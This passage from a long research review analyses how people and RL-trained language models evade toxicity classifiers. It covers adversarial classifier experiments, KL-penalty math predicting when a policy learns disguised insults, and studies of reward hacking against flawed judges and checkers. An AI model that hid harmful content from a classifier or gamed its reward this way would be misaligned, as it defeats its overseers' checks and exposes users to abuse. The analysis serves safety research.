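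This looks more like escalation than rotation, possibly because Instagram restricted particular strings, so any new spelling got through until moderators added it to the list. Each restriction made the simpler variants unusable and pushed users toward more elaborate ones. Users could also tell at once whether a tag still worked by searching for it.

Groups that used the variants had 15 to 30 percent more participation and support than those that used the original tags, and their posts contained more self-harm content. The restrictions did not necessarily make anyone more committed. The most committed members were probably the most likely to learn a new spelling, while casual visitors drifted away. If so, engagement per post would rise among those who remained, even if the restrictions had reduced the total audience.

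A study that tracks respelled tags will miss users who stop tagging. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the Hashtag*, examined communities of the same kind and found users who had dropped the tags. They identified themselves to one another by other signals, and the platforms' recommendation systems helped circulate their posts. The study is qualitative, so it can't establish how many users made this change. Its findings still mean that the growing complexity of the tags reflects only the behavior of users who kept tagging.

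### Attacking a classifier that retrains on the attacks

Experiments can show what people do against a changing classifier without relying on an archive. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowd workers to write messages that it would label safe but that would be offensive in a friendly chat with a stranger. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each, and saw the classifier's label after every try. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and started another round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to get past.

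| | Average points out of 5 | Attempts labelled safe | Collected messages with profanity | Collected messages with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier to beat | – | – | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Round 1 | 4.56 | 74% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Round 2 | 2.56 | 31% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Round 3 | 1.60 | 18% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

Retraining the classifier twice cut the evasion rate from about 74 to 18 percent. Profanity had nearly disappeared before the first retraining. Annotators also compared 100 messages from the first round with 100 from the comparison group. The first-round messages had more figurative language (19 against 11 percent), more often required world knowledge to understand (14 against 8) and were more often sarcastic (6 against 3). So people moved toward implied toxicity as soon as they had a classifier to beat.

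However, the researchers analysed only the messages that got through, so blocking alone could explain the whole drop in profanity. If the workers in round 1 had written exactly like the comparison group, about 18 percent of their messages would have contained profanity. The classifier blocked 26 percent of attempts, which is enough to have removed all of those messages.

Selection alone can't explain the initial rise in negation. If the classifier had blocked 26 percent of the messages and none of those contained "not", the share with "not" would have risen only from 2.8 to 3.8 percent. It rose to 5.8 percent, so the workers did write differently. By round 3 the classifier blocked more than 80 percent of attempts, so selection alone could explain the further rise to 9.8 percent.

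Training on the attacks helped more than training on extra data. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms and equals 100 for a perfect classifier. A classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 60 on new messages from the third round, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 14. However, the final classifier's flags were less reliable on the original Wikipedia comments, where 71 percent of what it flagged was offensive, compared with 85 percent for the first classifier.

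*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment of this kind on hate speech. Twenty trained annotators wrote about 41,000 hateful and harmless texts over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round. The annotators fooled it less often as the rounds went on. On HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate speech classifiers, accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first-round model to 95 percent for the fourth-round one.

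The share of hateful texts that expressed hate implicitly rose from 15 percent in the second round to 24 percent in the third and 29 percent in the fourth. Since the collection includes texts that failed to fool the classifier, it avoids the survivorship problem in Dinan and colleagues' figures. But the instructions changed between rounds. In the second round, annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers, and in the third and fourth they took inspiration from real hateful content online. They also produced half of the texts in these rounds by making minimal edits to other texts, without feedback from a classifier. The changes in instructions may have contributed as much to the rise in implicit hate as the retraining did.

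In the second round, some annotators found sentence templates that fooled the classifier and reused them, changing only the group being insulted. They did this partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned templates from then on. An attacker who wants successes and doesn't need variety will keep using one weakness until it stops working.

Success rates may also have fallen partly because the classifier had been trained on the same people's writing. Vidgen and colleagues found that a classifier performed substantially worse on texts by annotators whose writing it had not been trained on. With only 20 writers, the classifier learned some of their personal habits, so new attackers would probably have fooled it more often.

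### Why spam rotates and experiments escalate

The difference may come from whether defenders keep their old defenses. SpamAssassin's developers regularly deleted rules that had stopped being useful, and the 2009 release dropped 253 of the previous version's 636. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that spam of the kind best detected by the 2007 release became more common again in 2010, and they suspect that spammers had returned to a technique that the newer rules no longer detected well. Dinan and colleagues made such a return much harder by training each classifier on the attacks from all earlier rounds. Their final classifier did almost as well on the first round's attacks as the previous one (F1 of 78 and 79). Old tricks were therefore unlikely to work again, and the workers had to find new ones.

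People can also evade a retrained filter by relying on context it doesn't receive, rather than on subtler wording. In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, but the classifier still received only the reply. The average score rose from 1.60 back up to 2.89, against the strongest classifier so far. In one exchange, a person says that they cook occasionally but prefer to read, and the reply is "reading the menu doesnt count". These replies were shorter than the messages in earlier rounds and contained "not" about half as often as those in round 3, because the conversation now supplied part of the insult. Retraining on such replies helped more when the classifier also received the conversation, with an F1 of 66 compared with 59 without it.

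## Under what conditions should a trained policy learn to evade?

Whether a policy has a reason to disguise insults, as people do, depends on its reward. When training uses a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty, so we can calculate whether disguised insults should become more or less common. The formula assumes that training finds this policy, but in practice, a disguise that initially appears in one in a million outputs may never come up during training.

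### The policy that training aims for

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the goal of this kind of training as making the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible output for a given prompt, $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model write it, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The first sum is the policy's average reward. The second, the KL divergence, measures the policy's drift from the starting model. The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of drift.

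Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, fixes that and gives a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that $J(\pi)$ then equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The $\beta \log Z$ term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$.

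In other words, training should multiply each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z$ cancels when comparing two outputs, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

An output that starts out $k$ times rarer than another therefore has to earn $\beta \ln k$ more reward to become equally common. If it earns the same reward, it stays $k$ times rarer. Weakening the penalty does not change this ratio, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out. So if a classifier misses two tactics equally badly, the one the starting model used more often should remain more common.

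### A worked example

Suppose a prompt invites an insult and the starting model's replies fall into four groups. The groups' starting shares and toxicity scores are invented, and for simplicity every reply in a group gets the same score. The last four columns give the shares under $\pi^*$ in different set-ups.

| Reply | Starting share | Toxicity score | Toxicity reward only, β = 0.1 | Plus 1 for toxic meaning, β = 0.1 | Plus 1 for toxic meaning, β = 0.02 | Plus 1 and a normaliser, β = 0.1 |
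|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 0.02 | 99.4% | 0.8% | about 0% | 0.8% |
| Openly toxic | 7% | 0.95 | about 0% | 0.1% | about 0% | 0.1% |
| Implied toxicity | 2.9% | 0.20 | 0.5% | 90.6% | 16.3% | 99.0% |
| Respelled insult | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.05% | 8.5% | 83.7% | about 0% |

In the first set-up, the reward is minus the toxicity score. Harmless replies have a weight of $0.90 \times e^{-0.02/0.1}$, or about 0.737, and implied toxicity has a weight of $0.029 \times e^{-0.20/0.1}$, or about 0.004. All four weights add up to 0.741, so harmless replies make up 99.4 percent of the total. Both kinds of hidden insult become rarer, because harmless text scores better than either and was initially far more common. As in the earlier example with 1,000 texts, the evasion rate still rises, here from 30 percent to almost 100 percent.

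Now suppose the policy also earns a reward of 1 for any reply that keeps the toxic meaning, perhaps because a second model checks whether the reply is a convincing insult. Implied toxicity then makes up about 91 percent of replies. At this penalty strength, an extra reward of about 0.51 is enough to make implied toxicity as common as harmless replies, and at β = 0.02 about 0.21 is enough.

As the penalty grows, the policy shifts from the disguise that best evades the classifier to the one the starting model used most. The respelled insult scores 0.10 better than the implied one, but it starts out 29 times rarer. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that rarity is $0.1 \times \ln 29$, or 0.34, which outweighs the better score. At β = 0.02 it is only 0.07, and the policy uses respelling about 84 percent of the time. The two disguises are equally common near β = 0.03.

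A normaliser, which turns disguised spellings back into standard text, would raise the respelled insult's score to 0.95. The policy would then stop respelling insults, but it would be no more harmless, since nearly all its output would be implied toxicity.

The example suggests that a policy should learn to evade under three conditions: toxic meaning is rewarded, the starting model can produce the tactic, and the classifier misses it. If toxic meaning isn't rewarded, the policy learns to write harmless text instead. If the tactic has a starting probability of zero, it stays at zero, however much reward it would get. If the classifier catches the tactic, it gets no more reward than open abuse.

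The first condition has an exception, because the KL penalty can itself weakly favor toxic meaning. Suppose a prompt provoked abuse so reliably that the starting model gave a harmless reply only about once in 200 tries. At β = 0.1, hidden insults would then make up roughly half of the trained policy's replies, even with no reward for them, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

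The reward also limits which disguises are useful. If a second model rewards toxic meaning, it has to detect that meaning through the disguise. A code word that neither model detects as toxic would get past the classifier but earn no extra reward.

### Would the policy ever find the disguise?

Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy actually samples. If a tactic has probability $p$ in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ samples is

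$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A tactic with a probability of one in a million per sample has a 9.5 percent chance of appearing at least once in a run of 100,000 samples, which is a realistic length for a small experiment. The respelled insult in the example has a probability of one in a thousand, so it would appear about 100 times.

A policy is unlikely to learn an evasion tactic that appears only once. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a policy needs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out puzzle games. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer occasionally works instead. They controlled how often the games showed a player switching to the other tool after the first had failed. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO, using groups of attempts at the same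 puzzle.

Whether a run learned to switch tools depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A tenth of runs learned to switch when this number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine tenths when it was about 80. Most runs learned to switch for all nine of the rules tested or for none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine. When switching was too rare, training made it rarer, because the policy kept earning rewards for using the key. These failures were partly due to the limited number of attempts. No run had learned one version of the switch, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as many attempts.

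If the same threshold applied to disguised insults, a tactic used once in a thousand outputs would need about 35,000 samples for even odds, and one used once in a million would need about 35 million. These are rough guides, because the researchers say the threshold is specific to their puzzles and training recipe, and because toxicity rewards are graded rather than all or nothing. The way learning spread between rules may matter more. In one run, the policy never tried switching for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A policy rewarded for respelling a few common insults might similarly start respelling words it had never disguised before.

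### The most common mistake that works

Together, the second and third conditions can yield a prediction. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a policy produced each kind of bogus answer by how often a judge accepted it, and called the product exposure. The judges were language models that marked answers to mathematics problems, and some of them accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. A judge that accepts a bogus answer makes the same kind of mistake as a classifier that misses an insult.

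Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds of answer that the researchers tracked, and the model learned none of them in 300 steps of ordinary training. So the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model then learned to exploit the judge. The kind of answer with the highest exposure took over first in all 12. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the kind that the model produced most often came first in only 2.

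This suggests that a list of a toxicity classifier's weaknesses is not enough to predict which one a policy will exploit. The policy may learn a disguise that works half the time instead of one that always works, if it tries the less reliable one ten times as often. When the researchers blocked a winning answer with a rule, another kind of answer took over, the first time after only 10 or 20 steps. The normaliser has the same effect in the worked example.

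All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On an easy problem, most answers in a GRPO group are correct, so a bogus answer that the judge accepts scores barely above the group average. On the hard problems, such an answer received a boost about 2.6 times as large. Writing something harmless is an easy problem when a toxicity score is the whole reward, but when the policy must also produce a convincing insult, the obvious attempts fail and a hidden insult scores well above the average.

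*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports no starting rate below which a policy was safe from learning a rewarded behavior. Researchers at Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training services, secretly rewarded a small Llama model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. Before training, "whisper" appeared in most stories, "midnight" in 1.56 percent, and "Tuesday" in 0.16 percent. "Midnight" reached half of the stories after 18 steps, and "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100, when the experiment ended.

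The experiment shows that a tactic can look negligible in a test of a few hundred outputs and still take over, but it doesn't establish that a tactic can take over however rare it is at the start. All the starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so "Tuesday" apparently appeared once in 640 stories, and its true rate is uncertain. Even if the true rate was 0.16 percent, that is 1,600 times as common as one in a million.

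Other attempts produced much less hacking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Its report, *Investigating reward hacking*, found that models from the Qwen 3 family learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that models with a higher initial rate of hacking did not always begin frequent hacking sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem all changed the timing. Runs with the same training settings also differed by chance.

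### Human disguises in the training data

A starting model's habits come largely from text that people wrote, so every disguise that people post online can raise the probability that a model will use it. GPT-4o-mini decoded common respellings, so it had learned the convention, but a model that can read a disguise won't necessarily write one. The film-recap captions in Zhao's study disguised 5.5 percent of words connected with killing, and a model that imitated them faithfully would do so often enough for the disguise to appear within a few steps of training. A general-purpose model would use it far less often, because most text about killing is spelled normally, and mainly when the prompt resembles a post on a platform where people write that way.

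Training on text about evasion might also affect whether a policy learns to evade, even if the text contains no examples. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a model's tendency to exploit its reward but didn't demonstrate it. The models then exploited their rewards more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. If the effect is general, training on news stories about how people get around moderation could also make evasion more likely.

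A tactic's frequency is hard to measure when the tactic is too rare to show up in samples. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would use rare programming exploits by writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of about 3 in a billion, but the actual rate was about 3 in 10,000.

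The estimate was so low because the researchers had looked for deliberate exploits, while most of the early ones seemed accidental. Of the 56 exploits they examined at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5 percent came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Evasion could begin in the same way. A policy might misspell an insult because people often do, and training would reinforce the misspelling if it happened to score well.

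### Can training go beyond what the starting model already does?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, a policy should mostly rediscover disguises that people have already used. If it can produce new behaviour, those disguises are a poorer guide to what the policy will learn. Researchers have mainly used mathematics problems to study whether it can.

Much of the evidence suggests that training mostly reweights what a model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and reports that the untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 tries. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training and found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. *Primitives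 and Paths* (2026) points out that such comparisons have a weakness, because a model given enough tries can reach the right answer by accident, especially if there are few possible answers.

Small changes can still have large effects. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced only about 4 percent of the tokens but recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Just forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. So a policy could plausibly turn an open insult into a hidden one with very few changes, each of which the starting model might occasionally have made.

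*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if something outside the reward, such as a suitable sequence of tasks, first helps it succeed. Without that help, training has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly sharpens abilities a model already has but may unlock new ones near the limit of its competence.

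In practice, the number of samples limits which evasion tactics a policy can discover. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training can't reach an output whose starting probability is exactly zero, but this rules out almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability, however small. A policy can reach a disguise that nobody has used before if the disguise is a small step from something it already writes, or if each intermediate step earns a little more reward than the last. An elaborate new code is much less likely, since a half-finished code may earn nothing.

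### Collapse, over-optimisation and imperfect training

The four groups in the worked example leave out broken text. Suppose one reply in a million is gibberish with a toxicity score of exactly 0, and the toxicity score is again the whole reward. Gibberish then earns 0.02 more than harmless text, a difference no moderator would care about, but starts out 900,000 times rarer. At β = 0.1 it stays negligible. Below about β = 0.0015 it overtakes harmless text, and at β = 0.001 it makes up 99.8 percent of the policy's replies.

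Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, the best policy produces only the outputs with the highest reward, often a single one. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a penalty low enough to leave effectively one solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. People who evade filters use many disguises at once, partly because many people are writing for different readers. Training with a weak penalty gives a single policy no incentive to vary its disguises, so it may keep repeating one.

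Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward can also undo earlier progress. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a large reward model standing in for human judgement and smaller ones trained to imitate it. They trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked what the large one thought of the results. Its score followed the curve

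$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, $a$ reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the imitation's mistakes catch up. The true score rises, peaks and then falls, while the score that the policy trains on keeps climbing. Larger imitations trained on more data did better. The KL penalty worked only like stopping early: at a given amount of drift, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

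How far can a policy safely drift? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the answer to the amount of data behind the reward. If $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once the policy's drift $K$ reaches about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, further drift brings no real improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Because this limit grows logarithmically, increasing the data a hundredfold, from 10,000 comparisons to a million, justifies only about 50 percent more drift. Toxicity classifiers learn from ratings of single comments instead of comparisons, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

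It is less clear whether more capable policies exploit a flawed reward more. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount. By contrast, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents in four simulated environments typically earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly past a certain level of ability. A more capable model would also know more disguises, which makes the second condition for evasion easier to meet.

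Real training also stops before it reaches the best policy, so the disguise researchers observe may depend on when they look. In some of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, one kind of bogus answer became dominant first, then was replaced by another that the judge accepted more often. In the worked example with β = 0.02, implied toxicity would probably spread first, because the starting model uses it 29 times as often as respelling. Respelling scores better, so it would overtake implied toxicity later unless the policy had stopped producing respellings by then.

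## What do policies learn when a toxicity score is their whole reward?

In the published experiments, policies rewarded only for low toxicity scores mostly learned to write harmless text, as the formula for the best policy predicts. Some also became repetitive, and related methods steered models away from harmless subjects that classifiers tend to flag. Researchers have also trained policies to write prompts that draw toxic or false replies from another model. Those policies often kept writing the same kind of prompt, and some earned high rewards for replies the researchers weren't looking for.

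These results date from 2021 to 2024, and most come from GPT-2, a model released in 2019. A current model can be rude without swearing in many more ways, and might respond differently to the same reward.

### Training to lower the score

Most of the experiments use the sentence beginnings in *RealToxicityPrompts* as prompts. The policy writes several continuations of each prompt. Researchers take the highest Perspective score for each prompt and average those scores over all prompts. Many also report the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

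Two other measures track text quality. Perplexity measures how badly a larger language model predicts the text, so fluent text has low perplexity. Diversity is the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text, so repetitive text has low diversity.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compares PPO with its own method, also called Quark. The method sorts the policy's outputs into five equal groups by toxicity score and puts a group label in front of each output. It then trains the policy to reproduce the outputs given their labels, with a KL penalty. To get the least toxic text, the researchers give the trained policy the best group's label.

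In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) added GPT-3.5 to PPO as a critic. It marked the toxic passages in each output so that the training code could adjust the reward for those words. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) used PPO with a toxicity classifier they had trained themselves.

| Training | Continuations per prompt | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
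|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 large) | 25 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO (Lu and colleagues) | 25 | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 25 | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| PPO with a critic (Cao and colleagues) | 25 | 0.133 | 0.7% | 11.7 | 0.80 |
| None (GPT-2 large) | 4 | 0.192 | – | 9.6 | 0.95 |
| PPO, one reward per text (Wu and colleagues) | 4 | 0.130 | – | 11.8 | 0.94 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence (Wu and colleagues) | 4 | 0.081 | – | 9.8 | 0.95 |
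| None (GPT-2 small), toxic prompts | 20 | 0.642 | 70.0% | – | – |
| PPO (Faal and colleagues), toxic prompts | 20 | 0.174 | 4.0% | – | – |

The toxicity figures can be compared only between rows with the same number of continuations, because the highest of 25 scores tends to be higher than the highest of four. If every prompt were equally likely to draw a toxic continuation, getting at least one in 25 for 52 percent of prompts would mean that about 3 percent of continuations were toxic. PPO would have cut this to about 0.2 percent. Fluency and diversity fell only a little, and rewarding each sentence left both almost unchanged.

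The method also worked on Llama 2, a somewhat newer model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. When Cao and colleagues gave it instructions and an example to keep it from writing toxic text, it still produced a toxic continuation for 31 percent of prompts. PPO reduced this to 12.5 percent, and PPO with Llama 2 as its own critic reduced it to 3.7 percent.

In most of these experiments, Perspective provided both the reward and the final evaluation, so a policy that had merely learned Perspective's mistakes would also have looked successful. Faal and colleagues avoided this problem by training against their own classifier, as did Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*. Perspective's scores still fell sharply in both experiments. In the second, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52 to 10.5 percent.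 Exploiting one classifier's errors therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, these classifiers, like Perspective, learned from ratings of online comments, so they may share some of its weaknesses, such as missing implied toxicity.

Part of the improvement may have been specific to the classifier. Li and colleagues also ran PPO and Quark, and Perspective flagged a continuation as toxic for 13.0 percent of prompts with PPO and 11.8 percent with Quark. These rates are about three times those that Lu and colleagues got with Perspective as the reward. Other differences in training could also explain the gap.

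### What the policies wrote instead of insults

The trained policies often changed the subject to something bland. Faal and colleagues print continuations of five prompts, including "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being". The starting model continued that prompt with a swear word and an accusation, while the trained policy continued it with "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget". Where the starting model wrote about sex, the trained policy described a woman as full "of enthusiasm and constructive interest".

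When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy wrote gibberish, which is reward hacking but not evasion. All five examples soon start repeating a phrase or a fragment such as "prec" or "Recomm". Three of them mention a government or a report before the repetition starts, so official-sounding prose probably scored well.

The penalty that prevented this was quite loose. The training code adjusted it to keep the policy's KL divergence from the starting model near 18. A policy can drift that far by writing only texts that together made up one in 66 million of the starting model's outputs, since $e^{18}$ is about 66 million. That left plenty of room for rare disguises, but the policy had little to gain from them.

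Quark needed the penalty much less. Without it, perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 13.3, and diversity stayed the same, probably because Quark trains on outputs from all five groups, including the worst, which keeps the training text varied. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group, the policy lowered the average highest toxicity further, from 0.194 to 0.115, by reusing the same phrases. Perplexity rose to 21.9, and diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

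Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained policies to write positive or negative text. With the classifier's raw scores as the reward, both diversity and accuracy fell as training went on. To address this, they sorted the rewards into bands and added random noise within each band. The policy could still learn that one output was much better than another, but small score differences, which may reflect only quirks of the classifier, no longer had a consistent effect. They mention reward hacking as a concern with overly simple classifiers, but do not report observing it.

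### Did anyone look for hidden insults?

None of these papers reports disguised toxicity, and none describes a search for it in its main results. They measure toxicity almost entirely with Perspective, so insults that Perspective misses could have gone unnoticed.

The best available check comes from human raters. Lu and colleagues showed them pairs of texts, one from Quark and one from another model, and asked which was less rude or disrespectful. In comparisons with the starting model, raters chose Quark's text 21 percent of the time and the starting model's 7 percent, and had no preference in the rest. If Quark had mostly replaced open insults with veiled ones, its advantage should have been much smaller, because many raters would have understood the veiled insults.

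The comparison can't rule out rare disguised toxicity, because a veiled insult in one output out of 200 would hardly change these percentages. The texts were also short. Faal et al. and Cao et al. limited continuations to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for sarcasm or insinuation and gives a rater little context for recognising either. To rule out hidden insults, researchers would have to count them in a large sample of low-scoring outputs from before and after training. Even that count would be weak evidence about policies that are also rewarded for toxic meaning.

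### Avoiding harmless subjects

A classifier's false alarms also affect what a policy learns, because the reward penalises harmless text that the classifier flags. A person who expects a false alarm may disguise the word so they can keep discussing the subject, as the sex educators on TikTok did, but a policy trained only on a toxicity score is not rewarded for staying on the subject.

Suppose harmless texts about some group of people score 0.2 higher for toxicity than harmless texts about other things. By the formula, training with a KL penalty strength of β = 0.1 should make them roughly seven times rarer relative to the others, even if nobody intends it, since $e^{0.2/0.1}$ is about 7.4.

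In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues examined such side effects in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They used three methods other than reinforcement learning: removing high-scoring documents from the training data, generating up to four continuations and keeping one with a low score, and using a classifier to steer the model as it wrote. Each method selects for low toxicity scores, so policies trained with a toxicity reward could well have the same side effects.

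The strictest version of the first method kept only the 22 percent of documents that scored 0.05 or lower. The resulting model predicted all kinds of text less well, but its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

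Ordinary measures of fluency can easily overlook such a change. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the model's loss on a text of $n$ tokens rises by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

per token. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and perplexity is its exponential. Suppose a filter let through only one in a hundred texts about women. The loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most 0.046 per token, about 2 percent of this model's usual loss of 2.4. Such texts could become up to a hundred times rarer while the measure barely moved.

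Human raters agreed that the three methods reduced toxicity overall, but after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored high to be harmless. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Some of this disagreement follows from arithmetic. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones. If training reduces the toxic texts to 5 in 1,000, it flags 4 of them and about 20 harmless ones. Most of the flags are now wrong, although the classifier has not changed. Further training will mainly remove harmless text.

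Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings on dialect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts for the model with the strictest data filter. Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22 percent of the African-American English tweets and 14 percent of the white-aligned ones. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both. The raters often disagreed with one another, so their average judgement is not a perfect standard either.

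A better reward classifier can reduce the problem. Faal and colleagues trained theirs to recognise whether a comment is toxic and which gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation it mentions. This should help it learn that mentioning a group is not itself abusive. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 89, compared with 77 for a version trained to recognise only toxicity.

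After PPO with this classifier, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 37–52 percent to 2–3 percent for every identity group tested. A policy could achieve this by writing friendly text about a group or by changing the subject whenever a prompt mentions one, and these figures don't show which happened. Perplexity stayed about the same for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion, where the policy's text became less natural.

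### Does training remove the unwanted behaviour or suppress it?

Two studies from 2024 suggest that training mostly suppresses the unwanted behavior. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (Anand and Getzen, 2024) used PPO to make GPT-2 write more positive text, with a film-review classifier as the reward. The average positivity score rose from 0.27 to 0.80, but the model's weights barely changed.

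The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that promote negative words. Each layer of GPT-2 contains many vectors, or lists of numbers, that make certain words more likely when the text activates them. One such vector promotes "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless". PPO barely changed these vectors, but the network as a whole promoted negative words less strongly. When the researchers multiplied the activation of the most negative vectors by ten, the positivity score fell from 0.80 to 0.43, which undid about 70 percent of the improvement.

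The experiment is limited because its reward was sentiment, not toxicity, and because amplifying negative vectors might make almost any model more negative. The better evidence is that the vectors were still there and still promoted the same words. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same for toxicity in GPT-2 trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts instead of a classifier's score. The model wrote less toxic text, but the vectors that promote toxic words had not changed.

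Anand and Getzen also tried to make PPO remove the negative vectors by adding a reward for changing them. A small reward did not change the vectors enough to remove the negative content, and a large one damaged the model's ability to write. They did not find a setting that removed the negative content without damaging the writing.

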